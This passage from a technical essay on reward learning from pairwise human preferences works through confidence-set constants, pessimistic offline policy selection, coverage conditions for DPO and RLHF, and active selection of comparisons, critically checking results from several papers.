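The symbol "of order" hides constants, and here they are enormous. The guarantee of Li and colleagues requires

λ = 84√2·η(dL² + BL³), with η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1,

where L caps the length of the feature list and B the length of θ. In their experiments d is 4,096. Even with B = L = 1, λ comes to about 1.14 million.

A real comparison adds at most 1 to the matrix in any direction, because the slope is at most 1/4 and the squared length of z is at most 4. The data would therefore need at least 1.14 million comparisons to outweigh λ in one direction, even if all of them pointed exactly that way. Outweighing λ in all 4,096 directions would take about 4.7 billion comparisons, whereas the experiment on a fixed dataset used 30,000.

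Setting B = L = 1 is also generous, because it limits reward differences to 2 and κ to 9.5. κ can reach 172 only if BL is at least 2.57. If L stays at 1, λ then rises to about 1.9 million.

Almost all of λ comes from the dimension d. With B = L = 1, the part that controls the error of the second-order approximation is only about 280. The rest comes from a step in the proof that compares the running estimate with an average over random perturbations of it. The large λ therefore seems to result from the proof technique rather than the update.

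The same constants make the confidence set uninformative at realistic sample sizes. With 30,000 comparisons, B = L = 1 and 95% confidence, the explicit radius in the proof is about 14,600. For a pair whose feature difference has length 1, even if all 30,000 comparisons pointed in that direction and were as informative as possible, the guarantee would only place the reward difference within about 13.5 of the estimate. The cap on θ already implies that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

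Zhang and colleagues prove a bound with much better constants. Their theorem covers binary outcomes generally, so it applies to comparisons once the features are rescaled to fit its assumptions. In the same example, the margin shrinks from 13.5 to about 2.0, which is still wider than the range known in advance. Their margin would fall below 1 after about 2.6 million maximally informative comparisons in that direction, while Li and colleagues' would need about 380 million. A sharper proof about nearly the same estimator cuts the required number by a factor of more than 100, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many comparisons a reward model needs.

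Ranking pairs by uncertainty does not require the radius β, because β multiplies every width equally, but the ranking still depends on λ. If λ is 1.14 million, 30,000 comparisons can change a pair's width by at most about 1.3%. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on how different the two answers' features are, and hardly at all on what the learner has already seen.

In their experiments with language models, Li and colleagues used values of λ at least 1.4 million times smaller than the theory requires. Their damping term, which serves as λ, has a base value of 0.8, and the schedule that scales it during training never raises it above that.

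Li and colleagues also avoided building H̃, the matrix in the update formula. The update needs the vector v that solves H̃v = g. Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method, can approximate v using only products of H̃ with other vectors. Automatic differentiation can compute each of these Hessian-vector products with about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. Li and colleagues stopped after three steps, though an exact solution could take as many steps as there are dimensions.

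The published procedure computes the curvature of a loss function at the current weights and adds the damping term. The theory relies on a sum of curvature accumulated over past comparisons, but the procedure does not describe how to keep the contribution of comparisons that the learner has already discarded. Storing the sum would be feasible if only the last layer is trained. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes in single precision, far less than a model with eight billion parameters. The published shortcut becomes necessary once the developer also trains the earlier layers.

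Li and colleagues approximated the uncertainty with rejection sampling, a way of selecting among sampled answers, instead of computing the confidence width. Their language-model experiments therefore do not test the confidence set, though they are good evidence that a fast second-order update can train a reward model.

Experiments on smaller problems can follow the theory more closely. Faury and colleagues ran their algorithms with the exploration the theory prescribes, on problems with two and five dimensions, and obtained low regret. One version of their method sets aside any comparison whose slope the estimate cannot determine precisely enough. The main simulations never triggered this safeguard, which suggests that worst-case conditions can be rare. λ is also a far smaller obstacle at such low dimensions.

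### When the features change

All of these results assume fixed features, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. Features that change during training are a particular problem for a one-pass method, because the matrix H_t adds up feature differences from different times, and the sum makes sense only if each coordinate keeps its meaning. In the example with 100 comparisons on one feature and 4 on the other, if further training swapped the two features, H_t would assign high uncertainty to the feature with 100 comparisons and low uncertainty to the one with 4. A learner could rebuild the matrix by running the old comparisons through the new network, but only if it had stored them.

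*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) addresses a related problem in which θ drifts while the features keep their meaning. Before each update, its algorithm multiplies the old matrix by a factor γ slightly below 1 and adds (1 − γ)λI, so old comparisons gradually lose their influence. With γ = 0.99, the memory extends over roughly the last 100 rounds. If each comparison adds 0.25 in some direction, the matrix entry there levels off at λ + 25. The uncertainty therefore never falls to zero, which is appropriate if preferences may have changed since the last comparison.

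Discounting would also phase out measurements made with old features. But the guarantee does not cover features that change, and discounting old data quickly wastes good measurements if the features change only slightly.

The linear confidence set also doesn't account for errors in the model itself. It assumes that some θ reproduces people's preferences exactly, and measures only how much θ could vary because of chance in the labels. If the features miss something that people care about, such as whether a cited law exists, more comparisons will shrink the set around the wrong reward.

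### Uncertainty in neural reward models

When all of a network's weights are trained, a natural way to extend the width is to use the gradient of the score with respect to those weights as the feature list. Near the current weights, the score is approximately linear in small changes to them, so the earlier formulas still apply. But for a network with eight billion weights, the matrix would have more than 10¹⁹ entries, so a practical method has to approximate it heavily. The linear approximation also becomes unreliable if training moves the weights far enough to change the gradients. In 2025, Verma and colleagues introduced neural dueling bandits, in which a neural network represents the reward and the learner sees only which of two answers won. Li and colleagues class this as a method that refits by maximum likelihood, so the computation it needs grows with the amount of data.

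An ensemble estimates uncertainty without the matrix. The developer trains several reward models with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and treats their disagreement about a pair as its uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty is low if three models put the first answer ahead by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and much higher if they give −1, 1 and 3, although the average is 1 in both cases. For a linear reward, suitable random perturbations make the spread of the predictions approximate the width. An ensemble of ten measures that spread with a typical error of about 24% if the predictions are roughly normally distributed.

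Training and running ten separate networks with eight billion weights each takes a lot of compute. Ten last layers on one shared network add only 40,960 weights in total, but they all use the same features. If those features are identical for a true citation and an invented one, all ten layers will give the two the same score, and their agreement will look like certainty.

An epistemic network gets the effect of an ensemble from one model by adding a random number or vector to the model's input. Each value of this added input, called an index, produces a slightly different reward function. A small component attached to the main network usually processes the index. Training pushes the reward functions to agree on the comparisons in the data but lets them differ elsewhere. The developer can generate as many reward functions as needed by drawing new indices.

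The linear theorem gives no guarantee about either kind of disagreement, so a developer has to check the disagreement against held-out comparisons, for example by testing whether the reward model is wrong more often on pairs where the predictions vary more. That check covers only the kinds of answers in the held-out data, and a policy trained to raise the reward may produce quite different ones.

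## Training on a fixed set of comparisons

A developer who works from a stored dataset can't ask anyone to judge the new kinds of answers that training may produce. For this setting, theorists recommend estimating the reward, subtracting a margin for uncertainty (which they call pessimism), and choosing the policy with the highest remaining score.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with estimated rewards of 1.0 ± 0.8 and 0.7 ± 0.1. A greedy learner chooses the first answer because its estimate is higher. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the two ranges, 0.2 and 0.6, and chooses the second.

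With only two answers, the case for pessimism is weak. If both ranges are right, the greedy learner loses at most 0.6, when the first answer is worth 0.2 and the second 0.8. The pessimistic learner can lose 1.2, when the first is worth 1.8 and the second 0.6. This is because pessimism picks the answer with the highest guaranteed reward, which may not be the one with the smallest possible loss.

The case for pessimism gets stronger as the number of poorly tested answers grows. Suppose 1,000 such answers all have a true reward of 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest estimate will be around 1.3. The greedy learner picks that answer and gets 0, although the well-tested answer was worth about 0.7. The pessimistic learner scores the overrated answer at 0.5, so it still prefers the well-tested answer, which it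 scores at 0.6. A margin wide enough to cover the errors in all 1,000 estimates at once would be about 1.6, which would lower the overrated answer's score to −0.3. A language model can give far more than 1,000 answers to a prompt, so policy optimisation could select from many more overrated ones.

### A dataset on which the greedy policy fails

More data does not always cure this. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward converges to the truth, then constructed a dataset on which the policy that trusts this estimate fails however large the dataset grows. It has one prompt, four answers and the true weights θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

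| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. These fix the second weight near 0.1. Only the remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, gives evidence about the first weight. The better answer, a₃, usually wins, but a₂ wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When a₂ wins, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the cap on θ allows, to about 1.4. The estimated reward is then about 1.5 for a₁ and 0.1 for a₄, so the greedy learner chooses a₁ and loses 1.0.

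Further comparisons between a₁ and a₂ do not affect the first weight, so the expected loss stays near 0.27. Zhu and colleagues claim in their theorem that the loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500.

The estimate still converges under the distance used in the proof, which scales each error according to how often the data bear on it. The first weight is wrong by about 2.4, but only one comparison in n concerns it, so its error adds only 2.4/√n to the distance. As n grows, the distance shrinks to zero, but the policy keeps choosing a bad answer.

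A pessimistic learner subtracts a large margin from a₁ and a₂, whose rewards depend on the first weight, and a small one from a₄. A confidence radius of 5 gives a region that contains the true weights in about 98% of such datasets. With that radius, a₁ scores about −3.5 even after the unlucky comparison, a₃ scores 0, and a₄ scores about 0.1 − 5/√(n − 1). The learner therefore chooses a₃, losing 0.1, until n reaches roughly 2,500, and then chooses a₄.

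### The pessimistic value and its guarantee

For a policy π, let φ̄(π) be the average of the features φ(x,π(x)) over prompts from ρ. The pessimistic value is

Ĵ(π) = (φ̄(π) − v)·θ̂ − β‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹},

where β is the radius of the confidence set and ‖u‖_{V⁻¹} is the width in direction u. The formula gives the lowest value of (φ̄(π) − v)·θ over all θ in the confidence set.

The vector v represents a baseline, such as the features of a standard answer, so Ĵ(π) is a cautious estimate of how much better π is than that baseline. A baseline is necessary because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. For example, comparing two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives no information about the first weight, so the reward of either answer by itself stays uncertain. If one of these answers is the baseline, subtracting its features from the other's cancels the first weight.

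Let π̂ be the policy with the highest pessimistic value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2β‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{V⁻¹}.

To prove this, write J(π) = (φ̄(π) − v)·θ* for the true value, where θ* is the true weight vector. Subtracting the baseline lowers every policy's value equally, so the sub-optimality gap is J(π*) − J(π̂), which splits into three differences:

[J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

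1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence set contains θ*. The pessimistic value is the lowest over the set, so it can't exceed the true value, and the last difference is at most zero.
2. The learner chose π̂ because no policy has a higher pessimistic value, so the middle difference is also at most zero.
3. Only the first difference remains. With u = φ̄(π*) − v, it equals (θ* − θ̂)·u + β‖u‖_{V⁻¹}. The true weights lie within β of the estimate, so the first term is at most β‖u‖_{V⁻¹}, and the total is at most twice that.

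The only width in the bound is the one at the best policy. The first step fails for a greedy learner because its estimate can exceed the true value of the policy it chose, so its guarantee also requires a small width at that policy. Nobody knows in advance which policy it will choose, so the data would have to cover all the candidates.

The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*. Even if the data cover the best policy poorly, the pessimistic policy still does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well.

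Changing the baseline v doesn't change the true ranking of policies, but it changes the penalties and can therefore change which policy a pessimist picks. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the feature vector that appears most often in the data. In their counterexample that is a₂, which appears in every comparison. Measured from a₂, the only well-covered alternative is a₁, so a pessimist with a radius of 5 picks one of these two and loses at least 1.0, whichever way the single comparison went. The greedy learner does better, with an average loss of 0.27. The theorem still holds, but its bound is now about 10. The successful pessimist in the counterexample used a₃, which happens to be a good answer, as its baseline.

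The radius causes a similar difficulty. At realistic sample sizes, the explicit proofs give radii so large that every departure from the baseline gets a negative score, so the pessimistic method always chooses the baseline. A developer has to tune the margin by experiment instead, and the bound is then no longer guaranteed to hold with the stated probability.

### What the coverage term promises

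The bound depends on coverage only through ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{V⁻¹}. The earlier dataset has 100 comparisons on one feature and 4 on another. If the best policy differs from the baseline only in the second feature, by 1, this norm is 0.5. Adding 300 comparisons on the first feature would not change it, but adding 12 on the second would halve it.

Apart from constants and κ, Zhu and colleagues write the bound as √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times a coverage coefficient, which uses the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons instead of the sum. If the mix of comparisons stays the same as n grows, the coefficient stays constant and the bound shrinks like 1/√n. If the relevant comparisons become a smaller share, the coefficient grows. In the example, it rises from √(104/4), or 5.1, to √(404/4), or 10, after the 300 extra comparisons, which exactly cancels the benefit of the larger n.

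Zhu and colleagues prove that, for problems with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order Λ√(d/n), given enough features and data. Doubling the coefficient therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee.

The coverage term averages features over prompts before measuring their width, so it requires less than coverage of every prompt. Suppose the best answers to two equally common prompts differ from the baseline by +1 and −1 in an untested feature. An error in the feature's weight overrates one answer and underrates the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the policy's average value. However, averaging also makes the computation harder, because the penalty for an answer to one prompt depends on the answers to all the others. The learner therefore can't optimise each prompt separately.

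In 2025, Li and colleagues replaced V in the bound with the matrix that weights each comparison by its slope. Coverage then depends on both how the answers differed and how evenly matched they were.

UltraFeedback shows how the way a dataset is built affects its coverage. The original version has four answers to each prompt, each scored by GPT-4. Li and colleagues used a version that pairs the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three, so it never compares two of the lower-scoring answers. It also has no comparisons involving kinds of answers that none of the source models gave.

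The experiment on 30,000 of these comparisons measured how well the reward models predicted held-out labels from the same dataset. The one-pass method led mainly over the first 10,000 comparisons, and its lead was smaller with Adam. It also did better with a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on a mixture of several preference datasets, which supports the estimator. The experiment did not test pessimism, so it leaves open whether a policy trained on the pessimistic value would give better answers.

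### Coverage for DPO and for reward-based RLHF

Few developers compute a confidence set for a language model. Most rely instead on the KL penalty to keep the policy near the data, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for such penalties. The penalty is a rough substitute for a confidence set. If the reference policy generated the data, answers that are rare under it are also poorly tested, and the penalty discourages them. But it also penalizes departures from the reference policy that the data support well, and it does not shrink as comparisons accumulate unless the developer lowers the coefficient.

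How well the penalty works depends on which answers the learner measures it on. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with a form of RLHF that trains a reward model and then draws new answers from the current policy. Both methods use the same human judgements, because only the reward model scores the new answers.

One example of how DPO fails has three possible answers, a, b and c, and a reference policy that never gives c. All the comparisons are between a and b, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of a's probability to b's. A policy could move 90% of its probability to c without changing that ratio, and its loss would stay the same.

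Song and colleagues prove the failure under a stricter assumption, that the reward implied by the DPO policy is nearly correct on a and b. If this reward is 0.01 too low on both and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the policy gives a and b only e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of the probability they should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to c. Since the reference policy never gives c, the KL divergence is infinite, and the regularised objective is minus infinity.

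DPO's guarantee therefore requires global coverage, meaning that no policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. A policy could always give the reference policy's rarest answer, so C must be at least the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ answers of 50 tokens. A language model gives each of them some tiny probability, so a finite C exists, but the guaranteed bound on the loss is proportional to C and is too large to be useful.

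RLHF that samples fresh answers from the policy can work with comparison data that cover fewer policies. If the policy starts giving c, c appears among its samples and the KL penalty applies. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′. The reference policy scores at least −R′ with no penalty, so an optimal policy's penalty can't exceed 2R′. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most 2R′ divided by the KL coefficient, and the data have to cover only policies within that limit.

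This can still be a demanding condition. The formula for the best regularised policy implies that no answer becomes more than exp(2R′/coefficient) times as likely as before. With R′ = 1, this limit is 7.4 for a coefficient of 1 and about 490 million for a coefficient of 0.1. A weak penalty therefore allows the policy to change a lot, including towards answers that nobody has compared.

With explicit pessimism, the data only need to cover the best policy. Zhan and colleagues showed this in 2023 for a broader class of reward functions, but Song and colleagues consider their algorithm computationally intractable. Song and colleagues also conjectured that the KL penalty can't achieve the same result by itself, although Wu and colleagues' 2025 analysis gives conditions under which a greedy policy is enough for the regularised objective.

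These ratios treat every answer as separate, but shared features let a learner generalise to answers that were never compared. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference policy produces each answer a third of the time, and the data compare only the first two. Suppose people prefer the second. Training a policy that is linear in these features shifts weight towards the second feature, and the probabilities might become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both compared answers are now less likely, even the preferred one. Developers had seen this happen with DPO and found it puzzling. The policy has improved if the reward really is linear in the features, because the third answer is then the best. If the features are a poor guide to the reward, most of the probability has moved to a bad answer that was never tested.

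Song and colleagues tested a remedy called HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty on answers the model generates during training. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%, though RLHF with a reward model still had a higher win rate. The result fits the theory, but a stronger penalty on any kind of answer might have produced part of the gain.

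### Reward over-optimisation as a sign of poor coverage

During policy optimisation, poor coverage shows up as a growing gap between the reward model's scores and human preferences. The policy's average score keeps rising, but people's preference for its answers over those of an earlier version rises at first and then falls. Gao and colleagues documented this effect, called reward over-optimisation, in 2022. Zhu and colleagues interpret it as the failure of maximum likelihood that they describe in their counterexample.

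The example with a thousand poorly tested answers shows how large the disagreement can be. The policy moves from an answer worth 0.7 to one with an estimated reward of 1.3 and a true reward of 0. The reward model predicts that people would prefer the new answer to the old one 65% of the time, but they would actually prefer it only 33% of the time.

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the stored dataset does not reveal this problem. In the four-answer counterexample, nearly all such pairs would be a₁ against a₂, and the estimated weights predict those about as well as the true weights do. A useful test requires new human comparisons of answers from the current policy, collected at several points in training.

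Experiments by Song and colleagues give indirect evidence of the same problem. When they trained on the summarisation data for five passes instead of one, the DPO policy drifted further from the reference policy than the HyPO policy did, even though the DPO objective is supposed to include a KL penalty. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single instructions, rose from 26.0% to 28.4%, but its score on MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, fell from 8.10 to 7.75. With HyPO, the figures were 30.7% and 8.09. The differences are small, no margins of error were reported, and the models were already modest in 2024. Language models also did the judging, so the scores can't show whether people would have liked the responses less.

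Poor coverage is only one cause of over-optimisation. If annotators favour long answers regardless of content, the reward model will learn this preference even from well-covered data, and the policy will become wordy. More comparisons from the same annotators would not help, and a held-out test labelled by people with the same preference would not reveal the problem. When coverage is the cause, a few well-chosen comparisons can help a great deal. In the four-answer counterexample, ten more comparisons between a₂ and a₃ would reduce the chance that the greedy learner ranks a₂ above a₃ from 27% to about 5%.

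## Choosing which comparisons to label

A developer who can still order labels can fill gaps in a stored dataset. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples people label. Before release, it can pick any prompt and any two answers, even terrible ones, if the comparison is informative. Labels are expensive, so the aim is to train a good final policy with as few as possible.

Developers have usually drawn prompts at random from a pool. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty et al., 2024) constructs a case in which random sampling fails, and proposes labelling the pair with the greatest width instead.

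### What random prompts can miss

The example has N prompts, two features, and two answers to each prompt, a and b. The feature difference between a and b is (1, 0) for every prompt but one, and (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so a is better by α/2 on every prompt. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), so annotators prefer a with probability 1 − 1/N.

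With 1,000 ordinary prompts and one odd one, answer a leads answer b by 6.9 on every prompt and wins 99.9% of comparisons. A learner that labels 50 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing the odd prompt and seeing answer a win every time. Maximum likelihood then puts all the weight the cap allows on the first feature, giving weights of (13.8, 0). These weights rank the answers correctly on the ordinary prompts but put b ahead by 6.9 on the odd one, so the policy gives the worse answer there and loses 6.9.

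The learner fails because it has no evidence about one direction, as in the four-answer counterexample of Zhu and colleagues. The result is limited, though, because Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt and assume far fewer labels than prompts. Averaged over all 1,001 prompts, the loss is only 0.007. In a fixed pool, random sampling eventually reaches the odd prompt (with a 50% chance within about 690 labels), so the gap stays constant only if the pool grows with the budget.

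### Labelling the widest pair

In each round, the rule of Das and colleagues picks the prompt x and answers a and b with the largest value of

‖φ(x,a) − φ(x,b)‖_{H_t⁻¹}.

The learner measures the width of each pair of answers with the matrix H_t, which weights past comparisons by their slopes. In each round, it chooses the widest pair across all prompts, gets a label for it, and updates its reward estimate and H_t. At the end, it averages the estimates from all rounds and gives each prompt the answer with the highest reward under that average, without subtracting a margin for uncertainty.

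In the example, all the pairs start with equal widths. After the learner labels an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt's pair is wider because its feature difference lies mostly along the untested second feature, so the learner labels it second. If a wins both comparisons, which happens 99.8% of the time, maximum likelihood recovers the true weights exactly.

Mehta and colleagues (2023) earlier chose the prompt and one answer but selected the other answer at random. Das and colleagues choose both answers, and their bound on the gap contains √κ instead of the κ in the earlier bound. Li and colleagues use Das and colleagues' rule with their own one-pass estimate and get the same bound with less computation.

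### From widths to a guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's gap after T labels is at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms. To prove this, take any prompt x and let u be the feature difference between the best answer to x and the final policy's answer.

1. The policy picked its answer because no other scored higher under the average estimate θ̄, so u·θ̄ is at most zero. The true loss u·θ* is therefore at most u·(θ* − θ̄), which is the average of u·(θ* − θ_t) over the rounds. The confidence set limits each of these terms to β times the width of u in that round. The loss is thus at most β times the average width of u.
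2. In every round, the pair behind u was among the candidates, and the learner labelled the widest candidate. The width of u can't exceed the width of the labelled pair, z_t, so the loss is at most (β/T) Σ‖z_t‖_{H_t⁻¹}.
3. No slope is smaller than 1/κ, so H_t is at least V_t/κ. Widths measured with H_t are therefore at most √κ times those measured with V_t, where V_t starts from κλ times the identity matrix.
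4. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the squared widths, Σ‖z_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}, to 2d log(1 + 4TL²/(λκd)). The sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the widths under H_t add up to at most order √(κdT). Multiplying by β/T, with β of order √d, gives d√(κ/T).

The lemma limits how often the width can be large in any one direction. Suppose every comparison has a feature difference of length 1 in the same direction, and the matrix entry for that direction starts at 1. The squared widths are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to 5.2 after 100 comparisons and only 9.8 after 10,000. The learner can get more large widths by switching to another direction, but there are only d independent directions.

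The general proof uses the determinant of V_t, which grows as the volume of the confidence ellipsoid shrinks. A comparison of width w multiplies the determinant by 1 + w². Because T feature differences of limited length can increase the determinant only by a bounded amount, not many comparisons can be wide. The argument also needs λ to be large enough to keep the first widths small, and the value Li and colleagues use is large enough.

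The bound for a stored dataset included a coverage term because we couldn't know in advance whether the data would cover the best policy. An active learner doesn't need to know which answers are best, because limiting its uncertainty about the most uncertain pair of candidates also limits its uncertainty about every other pair, including the one that determines the loss on x. The bound therefore holds for each prompt as well as on average. However, the best answer must be among the candidates, so the coverage problem returns in another form if they are all mediocre.

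The factor √κ enters in the third step because the rule may choose pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. The proof must therefore cover the case where every labelled pair is as uninformative as possible.

The rate matches the lower bound in Das (2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper, up to a logarithmic factor and a non-linearity constant. In practice the guarantee is very weak. With d = 4,096 features and κ = 172, the expression d√(κ/T) is about 670 after T = 6,400 labels and falls below 1 only after 2.9 billion labels.

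### Optimal design and moderate reward differences

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, called optimal experimental design, of how to divide a budget among possible measurements. One criterion, D-optimality, maximizes the determinant of V, and another, G-optimality, minimizes the greatest width. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows that the same design achieves both for a linear model when the budget can be split into fractions. Repeatedly labelling the widest pair gradually approaches this design.

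V depends on which pairs annotators compare but not on what they choose, so a developer could plan every comparison before seeing any labels. That would suit the contracts Lambert describes, in which labels arrive in weekly batches. Planning is harder for logistic preferences because the information in a comparison depends on the unknown reward difference. A developer can start with a guess at that difference, or label a first batch and use the resulting estimate to design the next.

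A determinant criterion adapted to logistic preferences also favours different pairs from the greatest-width rule. Labelling a pair multiplies the determinant of H_t by 1 + σ′(z·θ) × width², where σ′(z·θ) is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted reward difference. The greatest-width rule ignores this slope, so it can select pairs where everyone would make the same choice.

Suppose an ensemble of reward models disagrees about two pairs. On pair A, half the models put the first answer ahead by 1 and half put it behind by 1. On pair B, half put the first answer ahead by 3 and half by 7. Three rules score the pairs as follows:

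| Rule | Quantity it maximises | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest width | Spread of the reward difference | 1 | 2 |
| Determinant | Slope × squared spread | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| Choice variance | Variance of the predicted choice probability | 0.053 | 0.0005 |

Greatest width selects B, and the other two select A. A is the better choice for someone who wants a good policy, because the models disagree about which answer to give. On B, the first answer is better whether its lead is 3 or 7, so an annotator will almost certainly pick it.

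Rules that favour moderate differences also have a weakness, because they use the current estimate to determine which differences are moderate. If the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair, the slope at its estimate is close to zero and the determinant rule skips the pair. Choice variance selects such a pair only if some members of the ensemble disagree. Choosing the pairs closest to an even split would also be a mistake, because the model may already have learned that people are evenly divided on them.

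### What 6,400 chosen labels bought

Das and colleagues tested a batch version of their method with GPT-2 on film reviews and Gemma 2B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, and reported improvements over random selection. Both models were small even in 2024. Li and colleagues ran a larger test on UltraFeedback, in which each method could use 6,400 comparisons from the training set, chosen in batches of eight. They measured how often the reward model predicted held-out labels:

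| Estimate and selection | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Time (s) | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted, random | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 | 67.36 ± 0.5% | 4,653 |
| Refitted, chosen | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 | 67.25 ± 0.4% | 4,701 |
| One-pass, random | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 | 66.80 ± 0.5% | 1,312 |
| One-pass, chosen | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 | 67.11 ± 0.5% | 1,325 |

With Llama and the one-pass update, choosing which comparisons to label raised accuracy by 1.46 percentage points. The error margins come from five runs. If they are standard deviations, this gain is nearly five standard errors and hard to attribute to chance, but if they are standard errors, it is about two. The 0.61-point lead over the refitted active baseline is weaker evidence, at 2.7 standard errors on the first reading and 1.2 on the second.

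The other three comparisons between chosen and random labels show no clear benefit. Choosing added 0.31 points for both the refitted Llama model and the one-pass Qwen model and subtracted 0.11 for the refitted Qwen model, all within the noise. The one-pass update cut the time from 4,982 to 1,489 seconds, while selection made every run slightly slower.

These results are only weak evidence about the greatest-width rule, because Li and colleagues replaced the width with rejection sampling. They paired the sampled answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This gives answers that differ a lot, but it also favours pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the most certainty. The stored UltraFeedback pairs have only two answers per prompt, so here the method presumably favoured prompts whose two answers had very different predicted rewards.

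Even the exact rule would have had too few labels. If no multiple of the identity is added to V, the squared widths of the labelled pairs, computed with the final V, always sum to the number of features. With 4,096 features and 6,400 pairs, the squared widths average 0.64, so at least one pair has a width of 0.8 or more. Even if all the pairs were evenly matched, the estimated reward difference for that pair would have a standard error of about 1.6. If selection helped, it was probably because the differences that matter lie in far fewer than 4,096 directions.

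### Google DeepMind's test with simulated preferences

*ActiveDPO* (ICLR 2026) criticises earlier selection methods for relying on weak theory or on assumptions such as a linear reward. A group at Google DeepMind avoided the linear assumption by training the whole network and using an ensemble to find informative pairs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues reported that their method performed as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as ordinary RLHF did with 200,000.

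They started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, after pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations. The method works through 200,000 training prompts in random order, in batches of 64. For each batch it does the following:

1. The current policy generates sixteen answers to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the choice probability for every pair among the sixteen. The method requests a label for the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the ensemble.
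3. The choices update the main reward model, then each member of the ensemble.
4. The updated reward model trains the policy on pairs from the labelled prompts and from 64 further prompts that need no labels.

The ensemble is an epistemic network whose members share the language model's internal features. Each member adds a small network that learns from the choices and another whose random starting weights stay fixed, which helps keep the members' predictions different where data are scarce. These additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

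In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since any preference between them would concern only the wording. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy update starts from the predicted probability that an answer beats its partner, minus one half. The update makes the answer more likely if this value is positive and less likely if it is negative. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the value, which they call an affirmative nudge. They use each pair in both orders, so the original signals cancel and the nudge leaves a small net push towards the two answers. A KL penalty also keeps the policy near a moving average of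 its recent weights.

A simulator made all the choices in the experiment in place of human annotators. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored both answers. The researchers converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and used it to draw a random choice. They then used the same simulator to compare the final policies with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator is much larger than the Gemma model, its preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. But the simulator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, while real annotators do not, and they sometimes get tired or misread questions.

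The tenfold saving is also only partly due to choosing informative pairs. Ordinary RLHF here collects every label on answers from the starting model, then fits the reward model and trains the policy once. The paper also tests a version that collects a new round of labels on the improved model every 400 batches, and an online version that updates after every batch but picks two of the sixteen answers at random to label. Both did much better than ordinary RLHF, and choosing informative pairs improved further on the online version.

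The larger claim, of a thousandfold gain, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w of each method after n labels, with a and b chosen to match the results. Extending both curves, they expect their method with one million labels to match ordinary RLHF with one billion. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the curve for ordinary RLHF by a factor of about 5,000.

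Small errors in b matter a lot when extrapolating this far. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at one million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for ordinary RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, although either method could level off earlier. The thousandfold gain is therefore a guess based on the assumed shapes of two curves, whereas the tenfold gain was measured under simulated preferences.

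### Odd answers, unsure annotators and large pools

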